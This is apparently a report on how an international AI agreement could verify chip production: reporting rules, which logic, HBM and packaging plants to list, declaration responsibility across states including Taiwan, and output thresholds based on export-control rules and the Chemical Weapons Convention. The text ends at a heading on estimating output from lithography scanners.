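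Field 9 requires the agreement to define its unit of computing power. Epoch AI compares chips by 8-bit operations. The MIRI draft uses either 16-bit operations or a measure that multiplies the number of operations by their length in bits. A chip that is unusually fast at 8-bit arithmetic could score higher on one scale than another.

Field 10 separates the notice of a shipment from its serial numbers because a plant that had to list every serial number 14 days ahead would have to hold about 66,500 finished chips in a warehouse at any time. At the 2025 price of an H100, roughly $31,000 by Scher and colleagues' figures, that stock would be worth about $2 billion.

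Honest operators will make mistakes, so the rules should make errors easy to correct while preserving the original record. An operator should leave the old figure in place, file a new entry beside it with the reason for the change, and carry the change through every later balance. For the first 60 days it could correct counts freely, since late test results will often change them. After that, any correction above 1% of the original figure, and any change to a serial number, should come with supporting plant records. If the operator files a correction after inspectors have announced a visit or asked about the figure, the verification body should treat the matter as an unresolved discrepancy until it has seen those records.

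The body also needs to add up the corrections over a year. Random errors should mostly cancel, while a run of corrections in one direction suggests a faulty method or deliberate misreporting. If the invented plant finished 142,500 chips every month and understated each month's output by 2%, it could hide 34,200 chips in a year without any single figure looking unusual.

### How often to report

A light annual declaration might give only the plant's address, installed capacity and total output in H100-equivalents. That is enough to enforce an annual cap, and it would still be far more detailed than the "scale of operations" that states report for their centrifuge workshops under the Additional Protocol. It would also disclose less about the business than monthly figures for completed wafers and good dies, from which anyone could calculate the plant's yield. Chipmakers will resist disclosing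 yield more than anything else.

Annual figures go out of date quickly. If a plant's capacity grew 2.5-fold in a year, in line with recent growth in AI computing power, the last declared figure would be 40% of the true one by the next report. Annual reporting also gives an operator a year to prepare a consistent false account, which it can adjust before reporting to fit what inspectors have seen.

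Monthly reports make cheating harder mainly because their fields depend on one another. An operator that diverts a tenth of the hypothetical plant's chips must leave 14,250 chips out of its reports each month. It must also hide the dies and 114,000 memory stacks that went into them, or overstate its failures, before it knows when inspectors will come. Frequent reports won't expose cheating if all the figures are false and nobody visits, but they commit the operator to an account that an inspector can check on any day.

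The workload of processing monthly reports looks manageable. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 facilities that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips. If 20 plants each reported about 20 numbers a month, the verification body would receive 4,800 a year. If one in a hundred contained an honest error, its staff would have about one error a week to resolve. Memory and packaging plants would add to this, but a small office could still handle the total. There would also be millions of serial numbers, but software can match them against the chip inventory.

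It would probably be better to split the data between regular reports and on-site records. Plants would send the verification body monthly counts of finished packages and memory stacks, with serial numbers on dispatch, and update installed capacity every 90 days. They would keep monthly wafer and die counts on site in a fixed format, where inspectors could read but not copy them. The verification body could then not check yields from its own office and would depend more on visits.

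An agreement could also start with less detailed reporting. Scher and colleagues sketch a path where the United States and China exchange annual confidential disclosures, including the locations and capacities of data centres, before they negotiate limits or production monitoring. These disclosures could include an annual capacity figure for each chip plant. Even then, operators should keep the monthly records from the first day, because inspectors who arrive two years later can't recreate them.

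## Choosing which factories to list

Hundreds of plants around the world make or package chips, and most have little to do with AI. The three kinds of plant that matter for AI chips differ greatly in how much of their work is for AI. Epoch AI estimated how much of each component the four largest US designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used in 2025.

| Component | World output in 2025 | Share used by the four designers | Nvidia alone |
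|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | $35 billion | about 90% | 69% |
| CoWoS packaging | about 640,000 wafers | about 87% | 59% |
| Logic wafers at 3 to 5 nm | about 3.8 million wafers | about 10% | 7% |

Another Epoch AI analysis, which assumes longer manufacturing delays for logic dies, puts AI's share above 90% for HBM and CoWoS and at about 12% for logic. The exact shares are therefore uncertain, but the gap between logic and the other two is far larger than the uncertainty. The HBM and CoWoS figures probably understate AI's share, because the remainder includes designers that Epoch AI does not track.

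Packaging and memory plants therefore give a much clearer signal. If the four designers raised their output by a fifth, they would need another 17% of the world's CoWoS capacity, which would be hard to miss in a packaging plant's figures. They would need only another 2% of advanced logic wafers, which could be mistaken for a rise in demand for phone chips. Outsiders can't measure logic output precisely enough to detect a 2% change. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates of TSMC's 3 nm wafer output in 2025 were 4% to 13% higher than those of SemiAnalysis, another research firm.

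Listing logic fabs also burdens far more unrelated business. A declaration covering all 3 to 5 nm production would include about nine wafers of other chips, mostly processors for phones, computers and servers, for every wafer of AI processors. Apple alone probably uses more 3 nm wafers than the four AI designers combined. Covering every TSMC fab would be much worse, since AI chips used about 2% of TSMC's 2025 capacity of more than 17 million wafers.

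Leaving logic fabs off the list would still be a mistake. Some AI chips use no HBM, and a fab can stockpile processor dies for later packaging. A state planning to leave the agreement would also care how many wafers its fabs could switch from phones to AI. Logic fabs may become better indicators, as AI's share of their wafers rose from about 7% in 2024 to 10% in 2025. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that Amazon's chip unit was getting more of TSMC's 3 nm capacity in September 2026.

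A reasonable compromise is to list logic fabs but require less detailed reports from them. Each would report its total wafer starts and capacity, and give a breakdown only for AI products. Apple's orders would appear only as part of a total. The number of fabs may be small. Scher and colleagues observe that most AI chips come from versions of TSMC's 5 nm process, which they think only two or three plants support. Their draft would nonetheless require monitoring of any plant "potentially producing" AI chips, a phrase that could cover every advanced logic fab.

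Memory needs a similar distinction within the same company. A DRAM fab makes ordinary memory and HBM dies on much of the same equipment. Even at SK hynix, HBM brought in only about 40% of DRAM revenue in the last quarter of 2024. The lines that stack the dies are a clearer sign of HBM production, so they should report in full. The DRAM fabs that supply them should report total wafers and the number sent for stacking.

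Memory plants also need their own declarations because HBM can be shipped without a processor. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung exported about 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese companies in December 2024, just before US export controls took effect. Huawei's Ascend 910B uses four stacks, so that was enough for about 1.75 million of them. Declarations from packaging plants alone would not have shown these stacks until they were mounted alongside processors.

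### The hard cases

A list could name companies, technologies or activities. Activities are the best basis because companies subcontract and technologies change names. A plant is then covered if it makes dies for AI processors, stacks HBM, joins HBM to a processor, or does the final test of an AI chip. The minimum size is a separate decision, but the following cases are difficult to classify at any size.

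**Pilot and research lines.** These lines develop new processes and make few wafers, but exempting them would leave a large gap. With the yields of the hypothetical plant described earlier, a line starting 500 wafers a month could make about 125,000 AI chips a year. Even if only 20% of its dies worked, it could make about 36,000. Pilot lines also hold a chipmaker's newest secrets, so they should report their location, main tools and wafer starts but not their yields. A line that begins selling AI chips should move to the full form. The Scher and colleagues draft restricts research that advances AI chip fabrication, so some of these lines might have to stop anyway.

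**Plants under construction.** *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, a 2025 paper, proposes watching for the construction of new fabs. States could save inspectors much of that work by declaring new fabs early, as they do enrichment plants. TSMC's Arizona site shows the range of stages that declarations would need to cover. In July 2026 its first fab was increasing production of 4 nm chips, the second was due to receive equipment in the last quarter of 2026 and the third in September 2027, and workers were preparing the ground for a fourth (Chen, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, 2026). By December TSMC had begun a fifth (Evertiq, *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus*, 2026).

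An empty building can't make chips, so the most important date is when the tools arrive. A state could register a plant when its owner applies for a building permit, declare the plant's design capacity 180 days before the first tools arrive, and then report installed capacity as the tools go in. This would be a small burden for TSMC, which announces its fabs years ahead, but it would matter more for companies that don't.

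**OSATs and other overflow packagers.** TSMC outsources some of its packaging. In June 2026 it signed a ten-year agreement to buy advanced packaging and testing in Arizona from Amkor, an American OSAT (Amkor, 2026). An earlier memorandum named Amkor's planned plant in Peoria, Arizona (TSMC, 2024). Wang (2026) reports that other partners are also expanding while TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains "extremely tight."

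If Amkor's plant were not on the list, it could turn dies from a declared TSMC fab into finished AI chips without anyone counting them. The plant should therefore be listed before it packages its first commercial AI chip. An outsourced packaging company's other buildings, which may package car or phone chips, can stay off the list. Requiring listed fabs to ship AI dies only to listed packagers could help enforce this rule.

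**Rival packaging methods.** A list naming only CoWoS would miss Intel's EMIB, which connects neighbouring dies through small silicon bridges in the substrate instead of a full interposer. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, answered questions about competition from EMIB in July 2026. TSMC is also developing a replacement for CoWoS, called CoPoS, which builds packages on square panels instead of round wafers. *TSMC fast-tracks CoPoS* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC's suppliers are under a gag order about it, so outsiders may learn less about CoPoS capacity than they know about CoWoS capacity.

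Panels also make it harder to compare capacity between plants, because a panel and a wafer hold different numbers of packages. A square panel 310 mm on a side, for example, has 36% more area than a 300 mm wafer and wastes less of it at the edges. A plant that replaced each wafer with a panel would report the same count but package many more chips. Packaging plants should report usable area, or the number of packages of a reference size, alongside any count of wafers or panels.

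The opposite mistake is to treat every advanced packaging plant as an AI plant. TSMC is fitting out packaging plants in Chiayi, in southern Taiwan. 赵 reported in *量产与动工同月落地、十年长约锁定北美* that equipment makers expect these plants to start mainly with a method for Apple's chips and add CoWoS later. Such a plant should register its location and tools now and start monthly reports when it first joins HBM to a processor.

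Making base dies for HBM should not by itself put a fab on the list. Logic fabs make some of these dies, but the work takes few wafers. An HBM stack measures about 11 by 11 mm, so a wafer holds roughly 520 base dies, enough for 65 B300s, whereas a wafer of processor dies is enough for about 22. The stacking plant should report how many base dies it receives. Each stack needs exactly one, so this number gives inspectors an upper limit on the number of stacks.

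**Test houses.** If a chip counts as produced when it passes its final test, whoever runs that test produces the official count. Many OSATs test chips as well as package them, but a separate company could do the testing, and untested packages could accumulate between the two companies. The list should therefore include test houses that do final tests on AI chips. Firms that only probe wafers before packaging don't need to be listed, as long as the fab reports the results.

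The memory and packaging lists don't cover AI chips that work without HBM. Cerebras, an American company, makes each processor from a whole wafer and puts its fast memory on the same silicon. Gaming graphics cards use ordinary graphics memory and can also run AI models. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer cards and general-purpose processors from their analysis. Scher and colleagues count a cluster's computing power instead of separating AI chips from other chips.

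A factory list still needs a threshold for which chips count, because the fab has to know which wafers to report. The designer could state each chip's peak performance when it places the order, and the fab would report any product above a set level, whatever memory it uses. An agreement that relied on high-bandwidth memory alone would give designers a reason to do without it, which is probably the strongest argument for keeping logic fabs on the list.

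Plants should also be able to come off the list. Under the MIRI draft, monitoring of a plant ends once the technical body has overseen its closure or conversion. A packaging line that goes back to handling phone chips could be removed in the same way.

### The host state or the owner's state

Chip companies own plants in other countries, so an agreement has to say which state declares them. TSMC owns its Arizona and Nanjing fabs outright and has a majority stake in one in Japan. The state where a plant stands can issue visas to inspectors, check exports at the border and compel the operator to let inspectors in. The parent company's home state has easier access to the head office, which decides where to make each product and holds records for the whole group.

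TSMC's fabs in Arizona are a good argument for making the host country responsible for declarations. If Taiwan declared the Arizona fabs and each party had a production cap, chips made in Phoenix would count against Taiwan's cap, which the United States would have little reason to accept. The fabs would also stay on American soil if the United States left the agreement, so any estimate of how fast it could build up computing power should include their capacity. The investment is too large to treat as an exception, since TSMC has committed $265 billion to the United States (James 2026, *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona*).

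The host rule complicates declarations of output, however. TSMC's existing advanced packaging plants are in Taiwan, so processor dies made in Arizona have to be shipped there for CoWoS packaging. If chips count as produced at final test, Taiwan would declare them. Once packaging plants open in Arizona, the United States would declare the same chips, even though world production would not have changed. Declarations should therefore show where the dies in each finished chip were made.

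Korean-owned plants in China are a harder case. SK hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi, and Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an. Neither plant is publicly known to make HBM, and flash memory is no substitute for it. But dies from a DRAM fab could go into HBM stacks if the process were suitable, so at least the Wuxi plant should be registered. Under the host rule, SK hynix would have to give production figures to the Chinese government, even though China's own memory company, CXMT, is its rival. Under the owner rule, South Korea would vouch for a plant that its officials can't enter without China's permission.

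It would probably be best for the host to declare the plant and for the owner's state to file a short matching list of its companies' plants abroad. A plant on only one list would prompt a question. The company could send sensitive figures directly to the verification body, so the host would see only the plant's address, capacity and total output. If China withdrew from the agreement, it could seize SK hynix's fab in Wuxi, so that fab's capacity should count toward China's. After a seizure, the fab would lose value over time without SK hynix's engineers and foreign spare parts.

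### Taiwan

The largest problem for the host rule is Taiwan's disputed status as a state. Using Taiwan's nuclear inspections as a model, Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the AI agreement's principles and accept routine and challenge inspections.

The nuclear arrangement began with a 1955 agreement under which the United States supplied Taiwan with nuclear technology and could inspect its use. The IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (1972) sets out how the agency took over the inspections. Taiwan and the United States jointly notify the IAEA of equipment and material transferred to Taiwan. The agency has 30 days to say whether it can place the items on an inventory, and it keeps a separate inventory for each government. The inventories also cover nuclear material processed in listed equipment and the facilities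 that contain that equipment. While an item is on Taiwan's inventory, the United States suspends its right to inspect it. If the IAEA can no longer verify an item, it removes the item from the inventory and the United States regains its right to inspect it.

The arrangement survived Taiwan's departure from the United Nations and the IAEA in 1971. In 1998 Taiwan agreed by an exchange of letters to the measures in the Additional Protocol, according to *IAEA*, a web page by the Nuclear Safety Commission, Taiwan's nuclear regulator. A new nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, signed through the two sides' unofficial representative offices, took effect in 2014, according to the Commission's *Taiwan-U.S* page. Inspections are routine, and the Commission's *Nuclear Safeguards Implementation in Taiwan* lists 68 person-days of safeguards work in the first half of 2025. A 2025 IAEA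 report includes Taiwan through a footnote that reads "And Taiwan, China". The report adds that its wording implies no opinion on any territory's legal status.

A similar three-way agreement for chips could start from equipment, since Taiwan's fabs depend on American tools much as its reactors depended on American technology. The United States and Taiwan would jointly list the fabs that contain such tools, and the verification body would inspect them. The United States had a right to inspect the nuclear equipment it supplied, but it has no comparable right to inspect a fab simply because the fab bought an American machine. The two governments would have to create that right before they could transfer it. Otherwise, there would be no inspection right to fall back on.

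China is the bigger difficulty. It was not a party to the nuclear arrangement, and Taiwan's nuclear programme was never central to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under the MIRI draft, China could also veto decisions about Taiwan's plants. China might demand to declare the plants itself or to send its own inspectors. Taiwan would almost certainly refuse both, because it regards the plants as vital to its security. The most promising compromise is for Taiwan's authorities to report directly to the verification body, with a footnote like the IAEA's. China and the United States would receive the same summary figures, and inspectors could come from countries that both China and Taiwan accept.

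### An illustrative list for 2026

The list below, drawn from public sources, shows which plants a declaration might cover at the end of 2026. The locations marked with an asterisk come from general public knowledge of the companies' sites, and a real declaration would have to confirm which buildings do the fabrication or packaging.

| Activity | Company | Sites | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | TSMC | Tainan\*, Hsinchu\* and Kaohsiung, Taiwan | Total wafers, with detail for AI products |
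| Logic dies | TSMC | Phoenix, Arizona: first fab | Total wafers, with detail for AI products |
| Logic dies | Samsung | Hwaseong\* and Pyeongtaek\*, South Korea | Total wafers, with detail for AI products |
| Logic dies | Intel | Chandler, Arizona\* | Total wafers, with detail for AI products |
| Logic dies, under construction | TSMC | Phoenix: four later fabs; Taichung, Taiwan: 1.4 nm fab | Design capacity, then tools as they arrive |
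| Logic dies, pilot line | Rapidus | Chitose, Japan\* | Location, tools and wafer starts |
| HBM | SK hynix | Icheon\* and Cheongju\*, South Korea | Full for stacking, totals for DRAM |
| HBM | Samsung | Pyeongtaek\* and Cheonan\*, South Korea | Full for stacking, totals for DRAM |
| HBM | Micron | Hiroshima, Japan\*; Taichung, Taiwan\* | Full for stacking, totals for DRAM |
| Packaging | TSMC | Taoyuan, Hsinchu, Miaoli, Taichung and Tainan, Taiwan | Full where the plant joins HBM to processors |
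| Packaging | TSMC | Chiayi, Taiwan | Registration until CoWoS begins |
| Packaging and test | ASE | Kaohsiung, Taiwan\* | Full for AI chips |
| Packaging and test, planned | Amkor | Peoria, Arizona | Registration, then full |
| Packaging | Intel | Rio Rancho, New Mexico\* | Full where the plant joins HBM to processors |
| Ordinary DRAM | SK hynix | Wuxi, China\* | Registration by China, matching entry by South Korea |

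SMIC, CXMT and other Chinese companies would belong on the list on the same terms, but there is much less public information about what their plants make.

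## Setting the size and technology thresholds

To decide whether a plant must be declared, an official needs more than the list of activities. The official also needs a technology test for what the plant can make and a size test for how much. A fab making chips for washing machines has many of the same tools as one making accelerators, and a university lab that joins one memory stack to one processor carries out the same activity as TSMC's largest packaging plant.

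### What a plant can make

Negotiators can borrow most of the technology test from US export controls. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes them, has defined advanced chips since October 2022, and the large chipmakers already sort their products by its definitions.

The definition for logic is in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which lawyers call the foundry rule. It covers chips made at the "16/14 nanometer node" or below, "or using a non-planar transistor architecture". Non-planar transistors stand up from the silicon surface, and most chipmakers moved to them at around 16 or 14 nm. The second criterion guards against relabelling, because anyone who slices a chip and puts it under an electron microscope can see the shape of the transistors, whatever the operator calls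 its process.

Other texts draw the boundary at 28 nm. The US rules on chip subsidies, in eCFR's *Legacy semiconductor*, treat logic of 28 nm or older as legacy, while Scher and colleagues define an advanced chip as one made at 28 nm or better, so the two classify a 28 nm chip differently. For a list of AI chip plants, 16/14 nm is the better boundary because it leaves out many fabs that make chips for cars and appliances.

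BIS had more trouble with DRAM. In 2022 it covered memory with a half-pitch (half the spacing between neighbouring lines) of 18 nm or less. In December 2024 it replaced the half-pitch limit with physical measurements from an industry roadmap. A month later it found that the roadmap described a theoretical model, so the new thresholds missed chips that memory companies were making. Under the corrected definition, a DRAM chip is advanced if its memory cell is smaller than 0.0026 µm², if it stores more than 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, or if it has "more than 3000 through-silicon vias per die". A treaty annex should take its thresholds from laboratory measurements of real chips.

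Through-silicon vias, the holes that connect stacked dies, are the most useful of the three criteria because they distinguish HBM dies from ordinary memory. The other two would cover almost every modern DRAM fab.

The US control list has a separate test for finished HBM. It covers memory with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*. Each stack in a B300 delivers about 1,000 gigabytes per second from about 121 mm², a density of roughly 8. The February 2025 version of BIS's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* lets companies from the United States and close allies ship memory below 3.3 under certain conditions. An agreement could use the limit of 2 unchanged, because the HBM in current AI chips is far above it.

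The foundry rule also deals with a problem that a treaty would share. A fab knows its own process but may not know what a customer will do with the die, because another company may package it. BIS found that customers could misstate a chip's performance and that foundries had no reliable way to check. So the rule reverses the burden of proof. BIS presumes that any logic chip at 16/14 nm or below is a controlled AI chip for data centres, unless one of these conditions holds:

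- BIS has approved the chip's designer, or the designer qualifies as "authorized" because it is based in Taiwan or a partner country and lets the foundry report on its orders.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, and attests that the package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without HBM the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.
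- One of 24 approved packaging companies, among them ASE and Amkor, gives the same attestation.

Nobody has to count transistors. The estimate for a package is

$$T \approx \sum_i \rho_i A_i$$

where $A_i$ is the area of logic die $i$ and $\rho_i$ the number of transistors that its process can fit into a unit of area. At roughly 90 million per square millimetre for 7 nm, a package reaches 30 billion with about 330 mm² of silicon. At 3 nm, with about 215 million, 140 mm² is enough. An H100 has 80 billion.

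Foundries must also send BIS quarterly reports on chips made for authorized designers, listing product names and quantities sold. These reports are the closest thing in current law to a production declaration for AI chips, but they exclude chips made for approved designers, who include Nvidia, Alphabet, Amazon, AMD and Broadcom. They therefore omit nearly all the AI chips that TSMC makes.

The rule is still in force in December 2026, but its exemptions have changed. In April BIS (2026) gave designers until 31 December to apply for approval, after which applicants keep their authorized status for only 180 days. A further rule took effect on 19 November. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reported that attestations by foundries and packagers no longer help designers based in, or owned from, China, Russia and other countries of concern, or those in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia,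 Thailand and Brazil. These designers now need US government approval. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) lists no changes to the DRAM or HBM definitions, and the new rule refers to the HBM category as an existing one. The new rule also formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that BIS never enforced, so that scheme's limits are no longer a model to copy.

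An AI agreement could adopt the presumption but not the list of trusted companies. BIS excludes any packager whose parent is based in China, and China would be unlikely to accept that in an agreement it helped to lead. The verification body would have to approve packagers itself, using criteria that a Chinese company could meet.

### How much a plant makes

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the best-developed size thresholds. It sorts chemicals into three schedules by how dangerous they are and how much industry uses them, and sets annual weight thresholds for each. Most have a lower threshold, above which a state must declare the plant, and a higher one, above which the plant is open to routine inspection.

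| Chemicals | Declaration above | Routine inspection above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: nerve agents, mustard gas and close relatives | 100 g, for a research laboratory | Any declared facility |
| Schedule 2: BZ, an incapacitating agent | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2: other toxic chemicals | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2: ingredients for weapons | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3: phosgene and others that industry uses in bulk | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
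| Most other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

The largest declaration limit is two million times the smallest, which lets inspectors concentrate on a few plants while still knowing where thousands of others are. Schedule 1 also limits each country's total holdings to one tonne. For Schedule 2, a plant must file if it exceeded the limit in any of the previous three years or expects to in the next, so one year below the limit doesn't remove it from the list.

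A similar set of tiers for chips needs to be based on a quantity that matters, such as the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents for an unmonitored cluster. Scher and colleagues chose that number partly because 16 H100s would need about two years to complete a training run of $10^{24}$ operations, the size at which their ban begins. Individuals also rarely own that many, since 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025, and smaller clusters would be even harder to find.

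Sixteen H100s use very little of a packaging plant's output. An H100 has one processor die of 814 mm² and room for six memory stacks, so it needs an interposer of about 1,700 mm². About 25 of these fit on a packaging wafer, by the approximation used earlier for dies. If 95% work, a wafer yields about 24 chips, and 16 H100s take two-thirds of it. A B300 needs a larger interposer, perhaps 2,800 mm², so a wafer yields only about 11 working chips. But each counts as 2.5 H100s, so 16 H100-equivalents take slightly more than half a wafer.

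The draft also limits a cluster's memory to 1,280 GB, the total for 16 H100s. Five B300s, with 288 GB each, exceed that limit, so an owner could keep only four unmonitored. One packaging wafer would supply nearly three such owners. A plant threshold that matched the cluster limit would therefore be less than one wafer a year, and every commercial packaging line for AI chips would exceed it.

For logic fabs, the number of H100-equivalents that a wafer can become depends heavily on the process. A fab's yearly output is

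$$E = 12\,W \times \frac{N y_d}{k} \times y_p \times h$$

where $W$ is finished wafers a month, $N$ the dies on a wafer, $y_d$ the share of dies that work, $k$ the number of dies in a chip, $y_p$ the share of packages that work and $h$ the H100-equivalents per chip. Take 1,000 wafers a month, with the 70% die yield and 95% package yield of the hypothetical plant described earlier. At 7 nm, Nvidia's A100 of 2020 has 62 dies on a wafer, one die in each chip and 0.315 H100-equivalents per chip, so

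$$12{,}000 \times 62 \times 0.7 \times 0.95 \times 0.315 \approx 156{,}000$$

At 3 nm, Nvidia's new Rubin has two dies per chip and, by the company's announced 8-bit figure, is worth about 8.4 H100s:

$$12{,}000 \times \frac{65 \times 0.7}{2} \times 0.95 \times 8.4 \approx 2.2\text{ million}$$

| Process | Reference chip | H100-equivalents per wafer | Per year from 1,000 wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|
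| 12 nm | Nvidia V100 (2017) | 5 | 64,000 |
| 7 nm | Nvidia A100 (2020) | 13 | 156,000 |
| 4 nm | Nvidia B300 | 54 | 648,000 |
| 3 nm | Nvidia Rubin | 182 | 2.2 million |

The 3 nm fab produces 14 times as much computing power as the 7 nm fab from the same number of wafers. Denser transistors account for a factor of only about 2.4, and most of the rest comes from six years of improvements in chip design. A new accelerator designed for 7 nm today would therefore exceed the A100 figure. Even the 12 nm fab, which is several generations behind, could make enough chips each year to fill a large data centre.

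The plant size at which routine inspections should begin depends on what a state could do with uncounted chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. A plant making 10,000 H100-equivalents a year could therefore fill a hidden data centre of that size every year. A plant making 1,000 a year would take a decade, by which time the first chips would be obsolete. The US government has set a limit of similar size on remote access. Under the November rule, a data centre needs a licence to give Chinese companies more than 12 million units of total processing performance (operations multiplied by their length in bits), or about 760 H100s.

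A ladder on these lines might look like this. The numbers are illustrative, and negotiators would need to test them against real plants.

| Activity | Registration and a yearly total | Monthly reports and routine inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging or final test of AI chips | Above 16 H100-equivalents a year | Above 1,000 H100-equivalents a year |
| Stacking HBM | Above 80 stacks a year | Above 5,000 stacks a year |
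| Logic wafers at 7 nm or below | Any capacity | Above 100 wafers a month |
| Logic wafers from 16/14 nm to just above 7 nm | Above 1,000 wafers a month | Only if the plant makes AI chips |

The HBM limits follow from the packaging limits because each H100 uses five HBM stacks. As in the Chemical Weapons Convention, the strictest limits apply to the activities with the fewest legitimate uses.

### How operators could get around the limits

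The simplest way to avoid a size threshold is to split production among small sites. If routine inspections started at 1,000 H100-equivalents a year, a company could run twenty packaging shops that each made 950, using only about 35 packaging wafers a year per shop, and produce 19,000 in total without a routine inspection. Fabs are harder to split, because a single modern scanner can print more than 100 wafers an hour and would sit mostly idle in a tiny plant.

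The remedy is to add up each owner's output, counting subsidiaries under the ultimate parent. Once the total passes the limit, every site that contributes to it must report, however small. The November export rule works this way for data centres, applying its limit to one site or to several "linked data centers" that share work. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to check whether BIS would count them as one. A state could still spread production among companies with no common owner, so the agreement also needs a national total, like the one-tonne limit for Schedule 1 chemicals. Each party would certify that its uninspected plants together made less than, say, 5,000 H100-equivalents a year. The MIRI draft similarly forbids parties to break up clusters of chips already in use, or rotate chips between sites, to escape monitoring. These totals would not catch a plant that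 a state conceals altogether, so inspectors would have to find it.

A company can also combine many older dies. Nvidia built the V100 for data centres, but its 21 billion transistors put it below the foundry rule's threshold of 30 billion. Eight V100s match an H100 in peak operations. They draw about 2,400 watts where the H100 draws 700, but a state with plentiful electricity might accept that. BIS counts all the logic dies in a package together, so a customer cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a large chip into several small dies, but it does not add up the dies in eight separate packages in one server.

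Declaring totals in H100-equivalents closes this gap, because eight V100s count the same as one H100 wherever they are. Memory declarations also help, because eight V100s use 32 HBM stacks and one H100 uses five. A state that fell back on old processes would therefore need far more memory for the same computing power. That is a good reason to keep 16/14 nm fabs on the register even when they make no AI chips.

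Designers also aim just below the limits in the rules. After the 2022 controls limited how fast a chip could exchange data with others, Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, which had slower links but about the same arithmetic speed. BIS tightened the limits a year later, after finding that such chips could train models nearly as well. Its guidance to foundries then treated a chip with HBM and at least 50 billion transistors as a warning sign. BIS later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed its performance limits, and that a customer could order a chip just under 50 billion and have another company package it into something stronger. The 30 billion limit followed. According to 이, the November 2026 changes were meant to stop Chinese-funded shell companies in Southeast Asia from splitting designs to stay under that limit.

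Each new limit has changed the threshold that chip designers try to stay under, but not their incentive to do so. An agreement could do better by applying its main limits to a plant's total output, because trimming one design would then gain little. But the total can't include every chip, because large volumes of weak chips would distort it. A recent phone processor can perform about 35 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or nearly 0.02 H100-equivalents, so a fab that made 200 million of them would appear to have produced 3.5 million H100-equivalents.

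A performance floor per chip is therefore necessary. A sensible floor would be 0.1 H100-equivalents, close to the lower of the two performance limits that BIS set in 2023. Any chip with HBM would count regardless of its speed. Phones and games consoles would fall below the floor, while the V100 and the strongest gaming cards would be above it. A company that designed chips to fall just under the floor would need more than ten packages without HBM to match each H100, and the resulting cluster would be slow and expensive. In January, a rule in the Federal Register (2026) instead paired a performance limit on chips for China with a volume limit, under which sales to China and Macau could not exceed half of US sales of the same product. The volume limit matters because a performance cap on each chip does not limit how many chips a buyer can collect.

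A fixed limit on computing power also allows fewer chips as chips improve. Under the MIRI draft, an owner could keep sixteen H100s, four B300s or a single Rubin outside monitoring. If the next generation improves as much as the last two did, one chip will exceed the limit, and every small company that buys one will need a monitored facility. Raising the limit would avoid this, but Scher and colleagues suggest it might have to fall to 8 H100-equivalents, because better training methods let a given amount of computing achieve more.

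A fixed limit on wafers becomes looser with every chip generation, which is dangerous. A limit of 100 wafers a month allows about 16,000 H100-equivalents a year at 7 nm but 218,000 at 3 nm. A fixed limit of 1,000 H100-equivalents becomes stricter, because fewer chips are needed to reach it, but this mostly adds paperwork.

Scheduled reviews are the usual way to keep thresholds current, but they depend on the parties agreeing. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body would reassess the cluster limit, and the United States or China could veto a change. Changes can also be slow. The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules took effect in 1997, and the parties first amended them in 2020, after the poisoning of Sergei Skripal with a Novichok nerve agent. That delay did limited harm because sarin is no deadlier now than it was in 1997, but a five-year delay for AI chips would cover two or three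 generations.

An agreement could avoid this by writing the changes in from the start, as BIS did with the steps from 30 to 35 and then 40 billion transistors. The wafer limits might halve every two years unless the parties agreed otherwise, so a deadlock would leave the stricter number in place. The technology boundary needs a scheduled review too. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can build a secret fab for leading AI chips today, because such fabs are too large and complex. But as the amount of computing needed for a dangerous system falls, simpler fabs will be enough to supply it, and the boundary may have to move from 16/14 nm to older processes.

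## Using lithography scanners and other tools to estimate output

Wafer limits work only if inspectors can estimate what a fab can make without relying on its owner's claims. The most promising method is to count the lithography scanners, because owners usually plan for them to be the slowest group of tools, which limits capacity. An EUV scanner cost about $150 million in 2021, according to SemiAnalysis' *TSMC 3nm Wafer Shipments Pushed Into Q1 2023, 2.5 Years After N5*, so an owner buys enough of the cheaper tools to keep it busy. A scanner also prints each wafer one small area at a time, while a furnace can heat a whole batch at once.

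Scanners are easy to count because so few companies make them. ASML is the only EUV supplier. ASML and Nikon both sell immersion scanners, the DUV type that prints finer lines through a film of water, and Canon sells simpler models. ASML's *Financial performance* records sales of 44 EUV and 374 DUV scanners in 2024, and 48 EUV and 279 DUV scanners in 2025.

An EUV scanner is also hard to hide from its maker, ASML. It weighs about 180 tonnes, arrives in dozens of containers and needs regular maintenance by specialists. ASML keeps engineers near its customers, and it solves about 95% of problems locally, according to *Our business strategy*. Service and upgrades brought in €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of the company's revenue.

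### From scanners to wafers

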